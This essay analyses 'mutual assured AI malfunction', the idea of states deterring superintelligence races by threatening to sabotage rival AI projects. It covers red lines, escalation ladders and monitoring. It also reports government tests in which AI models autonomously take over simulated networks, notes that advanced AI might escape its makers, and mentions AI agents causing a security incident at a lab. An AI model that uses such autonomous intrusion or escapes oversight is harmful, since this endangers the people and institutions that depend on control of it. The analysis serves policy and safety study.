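# Sabotage-based deterrence between AI powers when cyber offense is cheap

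## Deterrence, sabotage and the offense-defense balance

Deterrence is the use of a threat to discourage someone from doing something. A state that fears invasion can prepare to stop it on the battlefield, or it can try to convince its neighbor beforehand that invading would fail or would bring losses greater than the land is worth. Much of the theory developed around the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, when neither could stop the other from destroying it.

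Some strategists want to apply deterrence to artificial intelligence. They fear that one state will build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and gain a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist it. To prevent this, they propose that a state that gets too far ahead should expect its rivals to disable its project through sabotage. The best-known version is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025.

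States would carry out much of this sabotage through computer networks, which AI is making easier to break into. Easier intrusion could make threats of sabotage more credible, so that states hold back. It could also lead to attacks, mistakes and escalation that would otherwise not happen.

### What a threat has to contain

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force seizes, blocks or destroys something regardless of what its owner wants, while coercion uses the prospect of harm to influence the owner's choices. Jail can serve either purpose. Police who use it to keep criminals off the streets succeed when they lock up many of them, but if the aim is to deter crime, success means that few people have to be jailed.

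Sabotage can likewise serve as brute force or as a deterrent. A state that wrecks a rival's data center just to eliminate it is using brute force, and what the rival thinks hardly matters. When sabotage is meant to deter, each attack carried out means the threat has failed, though the attack may still be useful because, as Schelling concedes, people often communicate their power to hurt by inflicting some harm.

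A threat can change a decision only if the other side knows which act will trigger the harm and believes that the harm will follow, that it will outweigh the gain, and that complying will prevent it. People tend to forget the last condition. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment* that "One more step and I shoot" deters only with the implicit promise "And if you stop I won't." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. An enemy who expects an attack anyway has, if anything, more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner.

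A red line is the act or threshold that triggers the response, and a vague one tends to erode. Schelling describes a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. When no sharp break separates a small trespass from a large one, the trespasser can advance in steps that never quite justify a response. AI research also mostly advances in small steps, without sharp breaks.

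In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) applies Schelling's conditions to AI and doubts that states can deter its development. She argues that a government will struggle to convey a clear threat about a capability it cannot yet picture and has no reliable indicators for. And if everyone agrees that the capability would bring an enormous advantage, no available threat may be large enough. Sabotage could still have a role, because she allows that a state might influence a rival's calculation if it can credibly endanger the rival's data centers, chips and power supply.

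Cheap intrusion would affect deterrence mainly by changing how likely a state thinks it is to be sabotaged. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review of research on ordinary crime, Tyler (2024) concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment shapes whether people break rules more than any other factor does. The parallel with governments is loose, but if it holds even roughly, a rival that seems certain to get in may deter better than one that could do dramatic damage only with luck.

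### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains even if the act succeeds. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates denial with a driver who leaves nothing in the car and fits an anti-theft device. A law that sends car thieves to prison is deterrence by punishment. According to the Sea Power Centre (2025), an Australian naval research body, strategists first defined the two in 1960, in connection with nuclear weapons, and leading theorists regard denial as more reliable. One reason is that denial does not depend on anyone's willingness to carry out a painful reprisal afterward.

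A threat to sabotage an AI project combines deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment. If the sabotage reliably ruins the project, a state gains nothing by starting it, so the threat works by denial even though it relies on attack rather than defense. If the attack also destroys expensive hardware, it punishes the state too.

Some rough algebra shows what each part contributes. Suppose a state values success at *V*, spends *C* on the attempt, and expects sabotage to stop the project with probability *p*, at an added loss of *H*. Attempting it is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *C* − *pH*. If the state holds back, rivals may attack anyway with probability *q*, so holding back is worth −*qH*. The threat deters when

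(1 − *p*)*V* < *C* + (*p* − *q*)*H*.

Denial raises *p*, punishment raises *H*, and assurance lowers *q*. If *V* is 1,000, *C* is 50 and *H* is 100 (all invented figures), then even with perfect assurance (*q* = 0), sabotage has to succeed more than about 86 percent of the time to deter the attempt. If the state thinks it is just as likely to be attacked when it complies (*q* = *p*), the punishment term cancels out and sabotage has to succeed more than 95 percent of the time. With a prize this large, sabotage that usually succeeds may not be enough to deter a state. The calculation also omits what a state loses if a rival finishes first, which gives it more reason to make the attempt.

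### Stopping an act, reversing it, and striking first

Schelling coined the word compellence for threats meant to make someone act, which he distinguished from deterrence, or threats meant to keep someone from starting. In his example, a driver who parks across a road has finished making his threat, and whoever comes along must decide whether to collide. Making the parked car move is harder. An oncoming driver has to go so fast that he can no longer stop, which leaves the parked driver the last chance to avoid a crash. Compellence needs a deadline, and the harm often has to begin before the other side yields. It is also less clear what the other side must do to comply. "Stop where you are" is simple, but "Go back" doesn't specify how far.

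A state could use the same malicious code for deterrence or compellence. Threatening to sabotage any state that begins a forbidden training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model) is deterrence, while demanding that a state abandon a run already under way, or dismantle a data center, is compellence. If a rival has already crossed a red line by the time anyone announces it, the task becomes compellence, which is harder than deterrence.

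A preventive attack involves no bargaining. It aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, before any attack by that rival is imminent, as when one country bombs another's half-built weapons plant. A preemptive attack tries to beat an enemy who seems about to strike. Bismarck once called preventive war suicide from fear of death, but *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Robert Jervis, 1978) also quotes him as saying that no government that thought war inevitable would let its enemy choose the moment. Deterrence by sabotage requires assuring a state that restraint will keep it safe, and a state that suspects its rivals of planning a preventive attack will not believe that assurance.

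### What it means for offense to dominate

Jervis, writing about armies, defined offense as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to defend one's own. He split this into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The answer mainly affects arms races. The second is whether, with the forces each side already has, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. That mainly affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

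Writers use the term "offense dominance" loosely. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera admits in a footnote to his work on the causes of war that conquest is almost never easier than defense, and that by "offense dominant" he means only that offense is easier than usual. Here the term has a narrower meaning. Offense dominates when the attacker's cost of producing a given effect, divided by the defender's cost of preventing it, is less than one. This ratio can only be calculated for a specific target and goal. Suppose a spy agency can copy a company's email for $1 million and the company would have to spend $5 million to prevent it. The ratio is 0.2, so offense dominates. If the same agency would have to spend $50 million to wreck the same company's turbines and the company could prevent that for $10 million, the ratio is 5, and defense has the advantage.

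In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, disputes the common belief that offense dominates cyberspace. She compares the benefit of offense minus its cost with the benefit of defense minus its cost, and insists on making this comparison for specific operations between specific adversaries. She grants that the attacker has an advantage when both sides search a vast system for randomly scattered flaws, because the defender is unlikely to find and patch every one before the attacker finds one to use. But defenders have complete access to their own machines, can check software for common errors before release, and can keep scanning and updating it afterward. She attributes failures of defense mostly to bad management and the simplicity of the attackers' goals.

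This is a minority position but not a fringe one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars lean toward the view that offense has the advantage but have not reached a consensus. Slayton's argument also predates capable AI hackers. She found that skilled labor was the largest cost for both attackers and defenders, far exceeding technology. AI that can do skilled labor therefore reduces the largest cost for both sides, and her framework alone does not determine whose costs fall faster.

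### Getting in, staying in, and doing lasting damage

An attack on an AI project involves at least three tasks, each requiring its own effort and resources: getting into the system (access), staying there undetected until the moment of use (persistence), and doing harm (effect). For sabotage to work as a deterrent, the harm has to last. If a training run resumes the next morning, the attack has caused little more than a delay.

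Slayton finds that gaining access to computers is cheap but using them to cause physical damage is expensive. To sabotage machinery covertly, an attacker has to understand the machinery as well as the computers that control it, and engineers share much of that knowledge without writing it down. Collecting it takes human spies, who are expensive and run serious risks. Her main evidence is Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. She judges that it probably cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran and set the Iranian program back by less than three months. She adds that both sides valued the outcome at far more than they spent, so a state may still attack when offense costs more than defense. An AI training run falls somewhere between her two kinds of target, information and machinery. It produces information, but it runs on chips, cooling and power,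 and the people who know how to keep it going work inside the lab.

She gives less attention to persistence in her accounting, though a standing threat depends on it. A thief needs to get in only once, but a state that wants to deter for years has to be able to strike in any given month, while the defender keeps patching, replacing machines and looking for intruders. Cheap access partly makes up for this, since an intruder who loses one way in can look for another. But breaking in again takes time, and there may not be enough of it if a rival is close to finishing a dangerous model.

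### Does shared vulnerability bring war or restraint?

The usual worry about offense dominance starts from Jervis's security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, but that navy also threatened every other country with a coast. The dilemma eases when defense has the advantage, and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. This distinction is hard to draw in cyber operations. Slayton notes that a state may break into a rival's network only to watch for threats, and that the rival can easily mistake this for preparation to attack because the difference lies in intent.

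According to the standard reasoning, which Trager (2024) summarizes in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, an offensive advantage leads ambitious states to attack because they expect to win, and may lead contented states to attack because they are afraid. On Jervis's account, the continental powers believed in 1914 that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization and gain an insurmountable lead. They acted on that belief, but trenches and machine guns soon proved it wrong. Governments that overestimate what hacking can do could act on a similar mistake.

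*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* complicates the standard view with a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Their welfare is highest when defense has a strong advantage, falls as offense gains, and then partly recovers. Despite that recovery, war remains likely when offense has a strong advantage.

Nuclear weapons are a hopeful precedent. No country can defend itself against them, but Jervis treats the result as "the equivalent of the primacy of the defense" because an attacker will be destroyed in turn. Both sides can feel secure at once, and neither has to respond to every addition to the other's arsenal. MAIM draws on this precedent in suggesting that if every AI project is exposed to sabotage, perhaps no state will dare to race.

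The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak in places. A nuclear attacker expects ruin, while a successful saboteur may lose very little if the victim cannot identify the culprit or has nothing comparable to hit. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* calls the nuclear comparison misleading and likens much hostile behavior in cyberspace to crime, which states deter only imperfectly. Societies can live with some burglary, but people who expect superintelligence to give its owner control over everyone else have more reason to fear a single failure of deterrence. They sound like the advocates of the American hydrogen bomb whom Jervis quotes, who thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Russians got it first.

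In Jervis's analysis, nuclear restraint depends on weapons that can survive a first strike and still retaliate. Missiles in hardened silos can do this, but bombers that an enemy can destroy on the ground cannot, so their owner has to use them early or risk losing them. Secret access to a rival's network looks more like the bombers, because the rival can eliminate it by finding the intruder and fixing the vulnerability. A state that suspects it is about to lose its access therefore has a reason to use it now, even if its rival hasn't crossed a red line.

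## The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff between nuclear powers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict a similar standoff between AI powers, with sabotage in place of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

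The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction is that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state's survival, so the state would want to stop it and could do so through sabotage. Since every state can work this out, each should expect an attack if it races to build superintelligence, and should therefore hold back.

### A threat whether or not anyone controls it

If a rival builds superintelligence and can control it, it will have AI scientists and engineers better than any human ones, and it can invent weapons faster than others can counter them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defense of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) mention missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons, but they worry more about the pace of invention than about any single weapon. Such a state might find a way to disarm other nuclear powers, which would have little reason to trust its promises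 not to. In their example, American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

If the rival loses control, the system could harm everyone, including countries that had no part in building it. That risk would give even the rival's allies a reason to interfere. So a government can want to stop a rival's project without deciding whether people can control superintelligence.

The domination half of the argument works only if the rival gets far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubt that this will happen. They estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States and argue that it could steal American models to keep up. They also argue that nuclear powers could probably protect their arsenals well enough to keep deterring a state with better AI.

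Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a large gap to open through intelligence recursion, which they define as fully autonomous AI research rather than today's AI-assisted research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class AI research a hundred times faster than a human. If automation made research even ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. A recursion could therefore turn a small lead into a dangerous one, and human oversight would be weakest while it was under way.

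Governments would have to believe this before they acted on it. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people currently regard training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, nor do military hackers to prepare attacks on them, because that is their job. This is a good reason to expect preparation, but a weaker reason to expect a president or a party secretary to order an attack.

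### The escalation ladder

The case that sabotage is feasible rests on how companies build frontier AI today. They train it in a few enormous data centers that give off too much heat to hide or bury easily. The chips come from a fragile supply chain, and security at most labs is lax. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that developers in a race would rather spend on research.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder:

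1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade a project so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Overt cyberattacks, which visibly disrupt a data center or the services it depends on.
4. Physical attacks on data centers, which the authors think states will probably not need.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

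The first rung is not an attack. The next three work mostly by denial, because they target the project itself, and the top rung adds punishment.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) the default because states don't have to negotiate it; they only need to recognize the situation they are in. A state seeking an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion," and the likely result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

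Motive and means are enough to produce sabotage, but restraint also requires the assurance that Schelling described, and nothing in the default situation provides it. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to conceding this in their later essay. They describe the default as "unstructured preemption," in which escalation is unavoidable unless states cooperate, and MAIM as a stable form of deterrence that states could build from it.

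### Keeping the standoff stable

The original paper proposes that AI powers agree not to fortify their data centers. The proposal is modeled on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defenses so that each stayed exposed to attack by the other. Critics dispute this recommendation.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes that states make their escalation ladders known to each other. If each side has said in advance that it may respond with a cyberattack to an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop more capable AI on their own, the other is less likely to mistake that attack for the start of a war. The paper also calls for tight control of AI chips, because a published ladder would not deter extremists who get hold of enough computing power.

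A third measure is to expand the arsenal of cyberattacks, so that leaders can try to stop a project without using missiles. Training is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, which is an advantage under the proposal because it would help disguise sabotage and limit the diplomatic damage. A fourth measure is to build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. That makes a threat to strike more credible, but it also makes it easier for leaders to order one.

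Finally, states would use inspections to tell a dangerous project from a data center that just runs consumer chatbots. The authors suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a site and report only whether it complies, without revealing the owner's secrets. Inspections do more than the other measures to assure a state that restraint will keep it safe.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) note that deliberately vulnerable AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage them. This balance is harder to strike when intrusion is easy. If only a few states can carry out a difficult break-in, a lab can be vulnerable to Beijing or Washington but secure against everyone else. If AI lets criminals do the same break-in,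 the lab has to improve its defenses, which may shut out the governments too.

### A forecast and a recommendation

Critics have had trouble telling whether *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts sabotage or recommends it. Wildeford and Delaney make this complaint and assess the proposal only as a prediction. The paper denies advocating attacks, but the center's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes it as "a call to action" and not a theoretical exercise in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

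A commenter who defends MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article separates its prediction from its recommendation more clearly. The prediction is that states can already watch and cripple each other's large AI projects, and will want to if a rival's lead grows or its project looks likely to escape control. The recommendation is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability as technology changes, for instance by keeping their computing power concentrated and unfortified.

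The prediction and the recommendation depend on different evidence. The prediction is wrong if governments don't care or if their attacks don't work. The recommendation could still be sensible in that case, but a leading state that followed it would make itself vulnerable to a danger it could have avoided. If sabotage is coming, most of the upkeep measures look like ordinary accident prevention. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney has since restated the argument as three claims leading to two conclusions and put probabilities on them.

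A state could also refuse the arrangement. The United States, for example, might commit to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, fortify its data centers and conceal its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting mutual sabotage without coordinated red lines and escalation ladders.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works because seven features make devastating retaliation almost certain. They find that MAIM lacks four of these features (a clear red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding) and consider the other three doubtful.

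| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence between AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | A launch is unmistakable | Progress is gradual, and no step stands out |
| Visibility | The victim sees missiles coming | States may hide or disperse projects, and rivals may misjudge what a model can do |
| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | Attackers may imitate someone else |
| Survival | Enough weapons survive to hit back | Nobody knows whether the means of response would survive |
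| Effect | Retaliation gets through | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild or move |
| Control | Warheads stay inert until someone launches them | An advanced AI may escape its makers |
| Understanding | Both sides know all of the above | Few governments think in these terms yet |

The comparison sometimes pairs things that aren't equivalent. In MAD, the forbidden act and the response are both nuclear attacks, whereas in MAIM the forbidden act is building an AI and the response is sabotaging it. Some of the entries on attribution and survival concern attacks by an AI, which, as the commenter points out, is not what MAIM is about. A state whose AI project has been sabotaged can usually still sabotage another state's project.

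Hendrycks and Khoja go further and reject MAD as the standard. They argue that MAIM is preemption, and that its nearest precedent is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. A state disables a rival's project because it feels threatened, so there is no earlier attack to retaliate for. The victim doesn't need to identify the saboteur, since the prospect of losing the project discourages racing either way. They add that MAD held even when its assumptions came under strain, and that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

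The reply is right about denial, since sabotage ruins a training run no matter who carries it out. But it creates difficulties elsewhere in the proposal. The word "preemption" is contestable because it ordinarily implies an imminent attack, and a state that is training a model is usually not about to attack anyone. By that standard the sabotage is preventive, and *Superintelligence Strategy* uses that word. Hendrycks and Khoja can call it preemption only because they regard a bid for dominance through superintelligence as close to an act of war.

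Attribution matters again when sabotage is meant as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want the lower rungs of the ladder to convey growing alarm, so that a rival can back down before the conflict escalates. A rival can't heed a warning if it doesn't know who sent it or what it was about. The most deniable sabotage conveys no warning because it looks like an ordinary failed training run. It is therefore hard for a state to hide its role and warn a rival with the same attack.

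Fear of retaliation may also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who believed this might choose to risk American dominance rather than sabotage an American AI project. MAIM doesn't require the victim to retaliate, but it fails if potential attackers are too afraid of retaliation to carry out the sabotage.

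Preemption also gives states less assurance than retaliation does. Under a policy of retaliation, a state can stay safe by not attacking. Under preemption, its projects are in danger "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats." How safe the state feels then depends on how accurately its rival perceives those projects, and on whether the two have agreed what counts as a threat.

Critics at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state might as well pursue its AI program, since it loses the program whether it gives it up or rivals disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose less provocative methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would know that it was determined to race. These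 are reasons to expect delay and better information, which is less than the stalemate sought in the original paper.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), compares the proposal with the general literature on deterrence. He draws up seven conditions that a threat has to meet:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
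2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It credibly has the capability to carry out the threat.
5. It credibly has the will.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

He also doubts the last four conditions. Sabotage may only delay a project, a government may lack the resolve for overt strikes, and a delay is a small loss compared with a chance at world dominance. He allows that the prospect of losing a huge investment might still deter cautious leaders, even if expected value favored the gamble. But he considers the first three conditions, which concern the red line, the main weakness.

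Hendrycks has proposed drawing that line at recursion, which he defines as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that companies will get there gradually. Each generation of models speeds up researchers a little more than the last, much as Schelling's child waded out a step at a time, so a rival never has an obvious occasion to attack.

A line drawn earlier, at the abilities that make recursion possible, would be hard to apply because of how AI improves. A company that trains a model to be better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, even if it doesn't intend to. Developers can't reliably predict how good the next model will be at a given task, and they can improve a model considerably after the main training by training it further or connecting it to other software. A foreign government might correctly judge a training run harmless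 and find a few months later that the same model had crossed the line.

### How much time a rival would have

Even a clear line is useless if a state crosses it and reaches superintelligence before anyone can respond. Barnett and Scher use the term breakout time for the period a state needs to advance secretly beyond permitted capabilities. Deterrence requires that

*detection time* + *decision time* + *attack time* < *breakout time*.

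If a spy agency needs six weeks to notice a recursion, leaders need four to decide and hackers need two to act (all invented figures), sabotage comes in time only if the rival needs more than twelve weeks to get from recursion to superintelligence. Abecassis warns that some people think a recursion could plausibly be too fast for this, and that this is the last point at which anyone could act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the step from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would usually be enough time.

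Cheap intrusion could shorten detection, and it shortens the attack if the intruder already has access. It does not shorten the weeks a government spends arguing about whether the evidence is good enough, and it cannot lengthen breakout time. Barnett and Scher think breakout time may be very short once AI can automate AI research, even for a state with limited computing power. They suggest that countries might have to delete their most capable systems to lengthen it, but admit that verifying the deletion looks difficult.

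### What a rival could see

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that rivals would struggle to monitor each other well enough. They would mainly track chips, computing power and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and uses of data. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 needed far less infrastructure than comparable American models and surprised senior officials in Washington. Progress may also come too suddenly to track or be spread over many labs and sites. The spying needed to monitor a rival looks much like the spying needed to steal its secrets, so monitoring itself creates tension. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also lists the difficulty of spotting the threshold among the limits of the nuclear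 analogy.

A state may lose everything if it misses a real recursion, or start a conflict for nothing if it mistakes a new cloud service for one. False alarms could outnumber real ones because dangerous projects are rare. Suppose an agency watches 50 large projects, one of which is a recursion. It recognizes a real recursion 90 percent of the time and wrongly suspects an ordinary project 10 percent of the time. On average, it will have 4.9 false alarms for every 0.9 real ones, so about five in six alarms will be false. These figures are invented, but an agency would need to be very accurate to keep false alarms from outnumbering real ones.

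Arnold also describes how each side's suspicion could increase the other's. If each side expects the other to attack once it believes superintelligence is close, each has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They have a point, since governments would spy on each other and misread the results under any policy. But MAIM makes a mistaken estimate more harmful, because it ties an attack to the estimate and encourages states to build an arsenal for acting on it.

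### Vague lines and earlier lines

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. Laws against "unreasonable" conduct also influence people who couldn't define the word. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches humans in all areas) means too little to work as a threshold, but they think governments could start with a vague line and sharpen it through regular talks.

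The power grid is an easier case than AI research, though. The threat doesn't specify how much damage is too much, but both sides can recognize a blackout. With recursion, they may disagree about where the threshold is and whether anyone has come near it. Courts decide after the fact what "unreasonable" means, but no court does this for AI projects.

Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Both are far easier to detect than the degree of autonomy inside a lab, and they leave more time to respond. But states would have to forgo much of the benefit of advanced AI along with the danger. This fits the wider aims of his institute, MIRI, which favors an international halt to frontier development, whereas MAIM is meant to keep the benefits of AI and deter only the most dangerous projects. Hendrycks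 and Khoja say that the same monitoring could support earlier lines if a line at recursion proved too late.

A line based on computing power would still need revising. If a better algorithm lets a company do the same work with a tenth of the chips, last year's safe limit is ten times too high. Such a line would also forbid things that many firms already do, so a government would have to threaten a large existing industry.

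### Demanding inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of maiming gives states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular. To threaten an attack over a red line, a state has to be able to see when a rival crosses it. If it can see this only through inspections, it needs the inspections before it can make the threat meant to obtain them. He thinks the way out would be to threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI. That would be closer to blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

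Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and add inspections later. This partly resolves the circularity. Satellites can see a large data center, so a government could credibly threaten one whose owner refused to explain its purpose. But it could not credibly threaten a recursion running secretly on computers that the rival already uses for something else.

Arms control offers a discouraging precedent. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to support a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, so a ban on those tests required inspectors, but inspections also gave each side a chance to spy. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that the two sides signed later that year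 did not ban underground tests.

Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Data centers would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint body would check them. Each side would have warning of the other's large training runs, with no cap on what either could build. But access that reassures a rival also exposes secrets and weak points. Exposing weak points might be compatible with MAIM, which relies on projects staying vulnerable, but the state granting access would be helping a potential saboteur choose targets. Daley adds that a leading state that expects a lasting advantage has no incentive to join. Other states would most want to inspect that state's project.

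### The recursion line in 2026

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, so readers can see how the recursion line would work in practice. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic stated that no subset it measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic also noted that its own models had made the ratings.

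OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern," which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of labor for every human workday in the research organization. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and planning accounts for a minimal share of what the agents produce. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required human intervention at least once. OpenAI calls these measurements preliminary. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

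Neither company has literally crossed the line, since recursion means fully autonomous research, and companies may never cross it. OpenAI says even its planned automated researcher will work under human supervision. A company could get most of the acceleration while keeping a few people to approve decisions they barely understood, and truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, raised a similar problem in reviewing Anthropic's assessment of its own risks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

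A foreign government reading the published figures could conclude that automation is rising fast and that both companies want more of it, but not when they would reach recursion. If Anthropic's two figures are extended in a straight line, Claude would lead all of the research early in 2028. With steady exponential growth, it would do so before the end of 2026. Even then, Claude would be leading the work under supervision, which is still not recursion.

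The planner would also have to decide whether to believe the companies, which have commercial reasons to sound advanced and political reasons to sound safe. METR (2026) shows how little even a sympathetic outsider can infer from a company's own account. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original February report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

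Experts disagree about what the same facts mean. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes a 2025 workshop where the discussion started from a division between people who see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software. Statements from inside one company can also point in different directions. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that as OpenAI published its progress, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules.

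Spies would see more than the public does, but they might still not see what they needed. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, because of evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59 percent. Researchers moved other work onto most of the idle chips, and total computing use in the workloads that OpenAI analyzed hardly changed. A foreign agency that measured only how busy those chips were would have missed a major change in their use, and it could just as easily miss an increase in work on such models.

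### What the quiet so far means

Nobody has publicly shown that a state sabotaged a rival's AI project to slow its approach to superintelligence. In 2025, Abecassis asked why there were no visible threats or sabotage apart from export controls, and the question remains unanswered.

MAIM's defenders can answer that no project has come close enough to provoke an attack. That would fit their theory, but several explanations less favorable to it also fit the facts. Governments may not believe that superintelligence is coming, or they may think the gap between the leaders is too small to matter. They may fear retaliation, or prefer to keep their access so they can steal models. Some sabotage may even have happened already, with the victims blaming a bug. Nearly all of these explanations would result in no public reports of sabotage, so the lack of reports does little to show which is correct.

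The companies' behavior is more informative, because deterrence depends on what the people running a project expect. A company that feared foreign sabotage as it approached recursion would have good reason to keep quiet about its progress. OpenAI instead published a target date for its automated researcher and charts of how fast it was progressing. It paused some training in the summer of 2026 because its own agents had caused a security incident, not because another government had warned it.

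## AI hacking tests and the price of an intrusion

Slayton's framework left open whether AI would cut attackers' costs faster than defenders' costs. Researchers have since measured the effect on attackers by having AI models break into simulated networks, and the models have improved quickly. There is much less evidence about the effect on defenders.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. The AI model being tested starts with access to the network and works alone, using up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

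AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

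A model that succeeds in only 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, because the sample is so small. But the improvement is probably real, since the newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulation no model had completed before, which involves the computers that run industrial equipment.

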